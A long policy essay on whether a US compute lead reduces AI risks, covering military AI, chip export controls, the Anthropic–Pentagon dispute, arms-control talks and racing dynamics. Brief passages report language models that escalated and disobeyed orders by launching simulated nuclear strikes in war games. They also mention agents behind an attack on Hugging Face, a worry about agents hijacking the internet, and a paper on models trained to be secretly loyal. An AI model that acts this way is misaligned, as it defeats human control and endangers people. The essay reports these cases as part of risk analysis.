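A compute lead reduces the risks of automated warfare mainly by helping to stop a rival from becoming strong enough to start a war it expects to win. It could also make it more likely that machines on both sides escalate a fight before anyone can stop them, because the weaker side may hand decisions to machines to keep up. How often unreliable weapons kill the wrong people depends mostly on how carefully each army tests and uses them.

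An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects a target and attacks without further approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone whose pilot chooses the target from a distance is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons need no modern AI. Since the 1980s, warships have had air defences that can shoot down missiles automatically when people would be too slow.

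### Data centres, headquarters and drones

| Where the AI runs | Typical military uses | Chips needed | Effect of chip controls on a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Sorting intelligence, planning campaigns, cyberattack | Thousands, for heavy use | Fewer copies of each model, and later access to better ones |
| Headquarters, ship or vehicle | Combining reports, suggesting targets, assigning drones | One or a few servers | Small |
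| Drone or missile | Recognising and following a target | One small chip | Almost none |

A decade ago, American analysts could read only a tiny fraction of the intelligence their agencies collected. AI can now sift as much intelligence as thousands of analysts, according to *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026). A compute lead is most useful for this kind of work. With more chips, an agency can read more intercepted messages and compare more plans.

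The Pentagon wants AI at headquarters to combine reports from every service and help commanders decide faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software, already offered by defence contractors, that assigns drones to tasks and proposes how to attack a target. Some capable open-weight models fit on a single server with eight chips. China's army would probably not run secret operations on rented chips in Malaysia, but ChinaTalk's estimates put about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. One percent of those would fill 2,250 such servers. Halving China's total would still leave the army with plenty of chips if Beijing gave it priority.

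Anthropic writes that the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek publishes its weights and any Chinese contractor can adapt them. The purchases don't show that the systems work in battle. Chip controls can delay the next such model, but they can't remove the ones the army already has.

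### The chip in a drone

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers. For chips not designed or marketed for data centres, the controls on AI chips apply only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia sells robot and drone modules that fall below this limit.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
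|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin (robots and drones) | 138 | 8 | about 1,100 |
| Jetson AGX Thor (newer and larger) | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 |
| H100 (data centres) | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 |

Nvidia advertises twice these speeds for the two Jetson modules by assuming that the chip can skip half the arithmetic, but BIS does not count that speedup.

Ten thousand drones with one Orin each would have a combined TPP of about 11 million. Under the rule of November 2026, a Chinese company can rent more than that from a foreign data centre without needing a licence. Officials could lower the limit for small chips, but this would restrict chips that also go into cars, cameras and factory robots.

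Even a much stricter ban has let some chips through. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have blocked it from buying most kinds of useful chips, whatever their performance. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a Jetson Orin to find targets.

The war in Ukraine also shows how much damage drones can do with hardly any AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at the think tank CNAS, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that tens of thousands of drones were in use on the front lines. Most were remotely controlled, and they did not work together. Jamming gives both armies a reason to automate more, since a drone that can recognise its target can finish an attack after it loses radio contact. Such a drone needs one small chip and software trained on suitable video, and armies at war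 have plenty of that video.

Scharre expects a bigger change if thousands of drones can work together. A general cannot give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, which is why armies have companies and battalions. Software could coordinate 10,000 drones directly, allowing them to attack from several directions at once. Some of that software might run on large servers, but jamming would make it risky for a swarm to depend on a distant data centre.

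### Having the technology and using it well

Scharre argues that in most military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version. In 1940, France had tanks as good as many of Germany's, but Germany equipped its tanks with radios and concentrated them in fast-moving divisions. An army that spends more on AI or owns more chips still has to work out how to reorganise itself.

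Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability in targeting or swarm coordination, the government that controls the model can field that ability in "weeks, not years". This could be true where an army has already connected its weapons and trained its people, because it may then need only a software update. Most armies have not yet done this. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still urging the Pentagon to create a framework for measuring progress on its main programme for linking the services' data and commands.

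Anthropic also warns that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them in its economy and security services faster than democracies do. A democracy could therefore lose a seven-month lead in models if its army takes two years to approve new software. Its advantage in chips would last longer, because even a slow army can run more copies of an old model.

### The case for deterrence

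The military argument for a compute lead is that it could deter an attack even if the United States never used it. Suppose China is deciding whether to invade Taiwan, which makes sense only if it can win before other countries respond effectively. An American military with much more compute could notice the preparations sooner in satellite pictures and intercepted messages. It could compare thousands of possible responses, keep repairing its networks, and direct scattered ships and missiles even after losing some of its headquarters. Chinese planners who knew this would think the invasion more likely to fail, and might not attempt it. Anthropic calls an overwhelming American advantage in AI "a powerful deterrent to aggression".

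Even a temporary lead might prevent a war over Taiwan if it lasted through the years when Beijing thought it could win. The argument assumes only that America's leaders are less likely than China's to start such a war, not that they are especially wise.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that a treaty would be a poor substitute for controlling compute. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, so inspectors have no separate weapon to count. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign such a treaty and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They compare this to Germany's secret rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles. They propose that the United States instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and software as broadly as it can.

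They estimate that this advantage has a "half-life" of five to ten years, and think the longer end is achievable with good enforcement. That estimate deserves some caution because Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies and, as they disclose, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing it. Their broader point about inspection is stronger, and people who favour arms control make it too.

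Nuclear weapons limit what a country can gain from any lead in AI. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even extremely capable AI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or reliably block the retaliation. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or deliver a bomb some other way. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

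Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to win at every higher level of violence, so that an opponent gains nothing by escalating. If Fearon is right, AI cannot provide this at the nuclear level. It could still help deter a conventional invasion of Taiwan. But a government that feared a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first, even if the rival could not do so.

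### When machines set the pace

Stock markets have had crashes in which trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could follow. Scharre worries about a similar "flash war." A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices move too sharply, but two armies at war have no equivalent authority to halt the fighting.

Each side has a reason to speed up its attacks by removing human approval, even if it dislikes automated weapons. Suppose the leader's software takes 10 seconds to find and assess a target, and the follower's takes 30. If an officer on each side then takes a minute to approve the attack, the leader fires after 70 seconds and the follower after 90. If the follower stops requiring approval, it fires after 30 seconds and becomes the faster side without buying more chips. The leader may then stop requiring approval too, to regain its lead.

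A compute lead could therefore encourage a rival to give up human control. It can also help preserve human control in the leading army, which has less reason to give it up if it feels safely ahead. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of fighting. An extra minute matters little in a campaign that lasts for months, but it could lead to the loss of a warship when missiles are approaching.

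Better models will not necessarily be more cautious. In a 2024 experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries, with options from trade deals to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. These were games with models that are now old, so we can't infer from them how often a current military system would fail, but they are a reason for armies not to assume that more compute will fix the problem.

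Scharre's example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the warning system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a false alarm. Scharre thinks AI could also make such a crisis safer by checking warnings faster and giving leaders more time to decide. But that depends on leaders using the extra time to think, and on nobody letting the software launch weapons.

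### Weapons that hit the wrong target

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid harm to civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that these rules are difficult to follow if the army can't predict what its weapon will do. Automated weapons have also killed people on their own side, as in 2003, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq.

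More compute lets an army run more simulated tests before it uses a weapon. But Scharre points out that nobody knows in advance how the enemy will behave, so a weapon can pass every test and then fail in battle. A lead over rivals could give the army more time for testing, but only if its commanders choose to wait.

Senior American officers often promise to keep a human "in the loop". Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, notes that this is not official policy. The 2023 version, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

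Even a firm rule requiring a human in the loop would be open to interpretation. Curt Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, asks whether a pilot is still in the loop after switching on an autopilot that makes its own split-second targeting decisions.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026, the American government fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over restraint of this kind. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, but Anthropic refused.

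On 3 March, Hegseth declared that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. These dates come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August it won in California, where a judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September it lost in Washington by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority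 therefore thought the government did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm.

The Pentagon argued that soldiers might die if Claude refused a task during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had once refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The judges found the Pentagon's concern reasonable, although Anthropic had since fixed Claude's refusals.

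Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of broad legal importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court has not yet announced a decision.

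The ban remains in force for military contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department does not use Claude for "war activities". Earlier in the year it used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, even after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

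Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, agrees with the Pentagon that the government, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. She compares Anthropic to a company that makes one part of a fighter jet and demands a veto over how the air force flies it. She argues that voters did not elect Anthropic, and that a strict rule requiring human approval could be dangerous if it stopped the country from intercepting a nuclear missile automatically. Langlotz agrees that companies should not set military strategy, but he objects to a government threatening a company's existence because it dislikes the company's values.

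These positions are compatible. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier without labeling Anthropic a security risk, and Congress could decide by law which weapons and which kinds of surveillance to allow. Surveillance needs such a law at least as much as weapons do. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that agencies can buy Americans' personal data from brokers without a warrant, and that language models make it much easier to build profiles from it. She writes that the main obstacle for now is that AI companies choose not to allow this use of their models. An "any lawful use" clause removes that obstacle wherever no law prohibits the practice.

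The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. A country with only one frontier developer would have found this harder. When a democracy has several leading AI companies, its government depends less on any one of them, so a refusal by one company restrains it less.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call at the UN to negotiate an agreement. At the convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

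The conference agreed on a weaker plan. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an agreement over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The experts can start from the main elements of a text, which they had already agreed on among themselves.

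Ukraine depends on drones for its survival, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The United States, which has more compute than any other country, could have used its influence to get a binding agreement, but used it to help prevent one. Bargaining power reduces the risk of automated warfare only if the government that has it wants limits.

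### Could inspectors verify limits by counting chips?

Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. In June 2026, Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, proposed that countries monitor the compute used for military AI. They would exempt civilian AI to avoid harming privacy and innovation. Tamper-resistant equipment would record how much compute each military used, and a treaty could set limits.

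The proposal assumes that more compute makes military AI more dangerous in a predictable way, and that this link is stronger for military AI than for civilian AI. Fujimoto and Benz call this a hypothesis and ask for research to test it. The link seems most likely to hold for planning, intelligence and cyber operations, where an army benefits from running large models many times. It looks weak for autonomous weapons. The chips in 10,000 drones have about as much compute as 700 H100s, and a drone that chooses its own targets may carry the same chip as a remotely piloted one and differ only in its software.

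Inspectors would also have to know which chips were military. In the Cold War, they could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. But an army can rent ordinary chips from a cloud company, or take them over in a crisis, without changing them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose each country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading countries and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with separate hardware or watermarks. A country that wanted to cheat could still use civilian AI, so this would work best for exports and for governments that want to show they are complying.

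Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the treaty on biological weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, and that military AI may be harder to inspect. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

Some limits need less inspection because each side has its own reasons to keep them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the other's software, but both have reason to keep the agreement because a machine that launched missiles without orders would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, however many chips either side has.

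## Does seeking a compute lead create dangers of its own?

Seeking a compute lead can be dangerous because developers may hurry to stay ahead, rivals may retaliate or attack, and whoever controls the compute may use it against people at home. Supporters have reasonable replies to each objection, but most of these replies depend on the government using its lead to slow down, negotiate or accept limits on itself.

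### Who are the developers racing?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the closer the race with authoritarian states, the greater the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. A developer seven months ahead of China can spend three months testing and still release first, but a developer one month ahead can't. Anthropic similarly hopes a longer lead would give democracies time to set rules.

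But Anthropic's closest competitors are American. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview's cyberattack skills within weeks. The blogger Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with these two (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If Anthropic held a model back for three months, it would lose customers to OpenAI even if Chinese developers were seventeen months behind instead of seven.

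Anthropic's own policy reflects this pressure. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the view that companies are more willing to slow down when they are ahead, but extra chips for the United States as a whole don't put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

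*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. A rule that bound every American developer would remove the pressure they put on each other. The US lead over China would then determine how long the rule could last before a Chinese developer caught up.

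### Building more chips or holding a rival back

A country can widen its compute lead by building more data centres or by keeping chips from its rival, and the two methods affect safety differently. Suppose American developers would build a model with some dangerous ability in January 2028, and Chinese developers would match it a year later. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a developer that doubles its compute reaches each new ability about three months sooner.

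If the United States builds enough data centres to double its developers' compute, they get the dangerous ability in October 2027 and China still gets it in January 2029. The lead grows to 15 months, but the danger arrives three months earlier. If the United States instead halves China's compute, American developers still get the ability in January 2028 and China gets it in April 2029. The lead is again 15 months, but nobody gets the ability sooner.

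Export controls are a safer way to gain time than faster construction, because faster American progress also speeds up Chinese developers who copy American models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that relative progress on AI infrastructure needs to shift towards democracies, but that overall progress doesn't need to speed up. Many of their recommendations, however, would help democracies build faster.

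### Amodei's case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He says he changed his mind because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, which has made progress much faster since about the summer of 2026, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly trained agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

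He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so that they can report incidents and check that it keeps its promises. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
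3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

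In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asks Congress to pass three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of trying to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far too weak to justify speeding up the race.

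Anthropic's interests complicate the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company has filed draft papers for a possible sale of shares. A slowdown could worry investors, but rules that slowed every developer might protect Anthropic's position near the front.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

Whether the United States can slow down without China doing the same depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and fewer American discoveries to copy or steal. These figures imply that they would advance at roughly half their present speed.

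ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Distillation is one benefit of following, and another is that a developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help, instead of 6 or 7. It also adds about two months to the measured lead to account for unreleased American models.

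AI Futures Project's proposals show how much of that lead different rules might use up:

- Developers could have to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop frontier training.
- They could have to use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. This would leave 5 percent for improving their models.
- They could be allowed to use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

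OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so limiting that share to 5 percent would cut it to about a tenth of its current level. By the lag formula, a tenfold cut would set OpenAI back about ten months. If Chinese developers advanced at half speed during that time, they would close about five months of a seven-month gap. Halving the compute used for research would set American developers back only about three months. American developers could therefore slow down moderately and stay ahead, but a very strict limit would use up most of their lead.

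The argument that an American slowdown would also slow China is weaker if American companies prevent distillation, because Chinese developers would already be getting little American help and would have less to lose. But the American lead should also grow towards 13 or 14 months, which would leave more time for a slowdown. Whether distillation continues or stops, these estimates suggest that the United States could make no progress for about a year before losing its lead. The figure is rough, because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps.

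Preventing such copying completely will also be hard. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent, but ChinaTalk notes that customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses. Chinese developers can run that code to check it, then train on the examples that work. So they may still be able to copy programming ability, which is especially useful for building better AI and for breaking into computers.

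Companies could instead keep developing models at full speed and release them later. If they delayed each release by six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from the model, so the gap might hardly change. But the delay would not reduce the risk of accidents with unreleased models, as in the Hugging Face attack.

A faster race can also end with both sides having the same model. American companies cannot yet protect their models' weights against the best state hackers, so China might steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could end up further ahead if it slowed development while quickly improving security.

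The United States can therefore slow down alone for a limited time. AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But a government with a large lead can still feel that it has no time to spare. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

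### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country that tried to dominate through AI would provoke sabotage. They call this theory "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that built vastly more capable AI first might use it to disarm its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals would want to stop the project before it was finished. They could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt a training run, damage the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. Under this theory, if every country expects such a response, none will try to dominate through AI.

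To make such threats less likely to lead to a wider war, the paper recommends building large data centres away from cities and making clear which actions would provoke which responses. If its theory is right, a modest compute lead might be useful, but one that seemed likely to bring permanent dominance would be dangerous even to the leader.

Critics doubt that the threat would work like nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, point out that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but this theory requires a country to attack first because of what a rival is developing. It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance, since the same data centre can serve ordinary customers and train the next frontier model. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, argues that if AI begins to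 improve itself quickly, rivals may notice too late, so they would need to agree on earlier warning signs.

Sabotage might also fail, because a developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and move the work to another data centre. Bombing a data centre in Virginia could start a war between nuclear powers, so China's leaders might prefer to fall behind. If Fearon is right that AI cannot reliably disarm a nuclear power, they would also have less to fear from an American lead. But leaders can act on a mistaken fear, and a rapid acceleration in American AI would give them little time to check whether their fear was justified.

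### Data centres within range of war

In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. It also threatened OpenAI's Emirati site. The attacks show how vulnerable data centres are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a fairly ordinary 100-megawatt AI data centre at about $10 billion over its lifetime, while the kind of drone that Iran used costs tens of thousands of dollars. But the attacks are not good evidence for the sabotage theory, because Iran was already at war with the United States and there is no sign that it wanted to stop a particular model.

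Companies may keep building in the Gulf anyway. By one estimate, the cost of insuring $100 million of property there against war rose nineteenfold, to $5 million. But in the Carnegie model, a six-month delay and higher costs leave an Emirati data centre's return only 1.7 percent below that of an American one. With a year's delay and still higher costs, the difference is 7.8 percent. An investor might accept either return, but the US government has more to lose because it might have to defend the data centres or do without their compute during a war.

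A Gulf government might also misuse the compute it hosts. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that undemocratic governments could seize data centres on their territory and use the AI running there. He worries about this less than about China, because running a model does not enable a country to develop better ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest spreading data centres across many allied countries, which would also limit how much of the total a single war could destroy.

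The United States cannot spread its chip supply as easily, because TSMC makes the chips mostly in Taiwan, within reach of Chinese missiles. If a blockade or invasion stopped production, American companies would lose most of their supply of new chips. Chips already in data centres would keep running, so the American lead would shrink over several years as they wore out.

Export controls may slightly weaken one reason for China to leave Taiwan alone, because a country that can't buy the island's best chips loses less if the factories stop. But Chinese industry still needs many other Taiwanese chips, and a war would damage much more than China's supply of AI chips. AI would more plausibly affect the timing of any attack. If China's leaders expected the American military advantage to keep growing, they might see less reason to wait. Anthropic hopes that the same advantage would persuade them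 not to attack. It is hard to know in advance which effect would be stronger.

### Retaliation through trade

China can also respond with export controls of its own. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics. In October 2025, after the United States extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, including case-by-case checks on those used for advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met, China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States did the same with its restrictions on subsidiaries.

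InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the United States and China were still working on American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals when their leaders met in Washington in September 2026. American data centres also depend on China in other ways. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that American buyers already wait more than two years on average for large electrical transformers, and that many critical parts for them come from China.

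The threat of retaliation may discourage the government from enforcing controls. Trump suggested that his officials delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, which would fit this pattern. Supporters of controls can reply that giving in would teach Beijing that such threats work. They also want democracies to invest together in processing minerals. That would make retaliation less effective, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

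### Did the lead help the talks with China?

At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. As ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, the White House calls the discussions a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI. China's State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". Both said the next meeting would take place by the end of November.

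In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The talks were still due on 17 November, a day after the United States released its rule against renting compute to Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

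In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said the United States and China would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The United States has no such federal law, and OpenAI didn't trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after it happened. If the attack had targeted Chinese computers, a warning channel would not have helped China during that week.

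The compute lead probably did little to bring about the agreement. The United States did not give up any chip controls in exchange, and China accepted no limits on its models. Both countries benefit from warnings about accidents, regardless of which has more chips. The same was true of their 2024 agreement to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

The rivalry between the United States and China may have limited what they were willing to discuss. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A larger US lead might persuade Beijing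 that it cannot win and should negotiate, but it might also make Beijing more suspicious of any agreement that would preserve that lead.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat is useful only if the United States is willing to withdraw it when China agrees. Amodei wants to slow AI down together with China but keep the chip controls, so China could reasonably see his plan as the kind of deal Salib expects it to refuse. The Chinese newspaper Global Times has called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in technology.

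The way Americans describe the race may also matter. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that early concern about misuse of AI turned into a focus on China. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial approach makes good outcomes less likely. These positions are compatible, since a government can withhold chips without announcing that it intends to dominate. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes that the US and Chinese governments add loss of control, self-improving AI and crisis escalation to their talks.

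### Who could misuse the compute at home?

Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that AI gives governments a reach into individuals' lives that "the tyrants of the 20th century could only dream of". He was mainly worried about Beijing, but he also asked whether governments that use AI will remain subject to elections and other checks. A compute lead does not guarantee that a democracy's own government will remain subject to them.

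Surveillance takes little compute. Suppose an agency wanted a model to read 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, of each American's messages every day. For 340 million people, that comes to 1.7 trillion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, it would cost $1.7 million a day, or about $620 million a year, which is less than 1% of the roughly $100 billion that American intelligence agencies spend annually. The agency would still have to obtain the messages, but it wouldn't need a compute lead to read them. Giving up the lead would therefore do little to protect people's privacy, and a law against collecting their messages could protect it much more.

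A large share of compute matters more to someone who wants to seize power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that autocrats have depended on workers who might demand rights and on armies that might turn against them. AI could reduce both kinds of dependence. An elected leader who wants to stay in office illegally also needs officials, police and soldiers to obey, and some may refuse. AI systems loyal to the leader could do more of their work if the leader had enough chips to run the systems and enough weapons or computer systems for them to control.

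Company leaders could try something similar. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone at an AI developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If the government later used that model in its army, the model would still be loyal to that person. The paper also warns about a small group having sole access to abilities such as cyberattack or military planning. Amodei counts AI companies themselves among the possible threats, because they control large data centres and the best models and can influence huge numbers of users.

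These dangers are speculative, because current AI cannot replace most soldiers or officials. But safeguards would be harder to introduce after someone had begun to misuse AI. The table lists several safeguards that researchers and companies have proposed.

| Safeguard | Whom it could restrain | How it could fail | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Company leaders | The company limits what they can see or publish | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has promised to |
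| Tests for secret loyalties | Company leaders and staff | Testers miss a well-hidden loyalty | No federal law requires them |
| Models that refuse to help anyone seize power | Officials and company leaders | Someone trains a version that obeys | Each company decides |
| Limits on buying personal data | Officials | Agencies ignore the law or get data another way | Proposed, but not federal law |
| Several independent developers | Mainly company leaders | Officials find a supplier that obeys | Already true in the United States |

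Some safeguards conflict with efforts to protect the lead. Restricting access to a model gives a Chinese spy fewer chances, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice misuse. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem, because a few trusted people can check a company's work without publishing its secrets.

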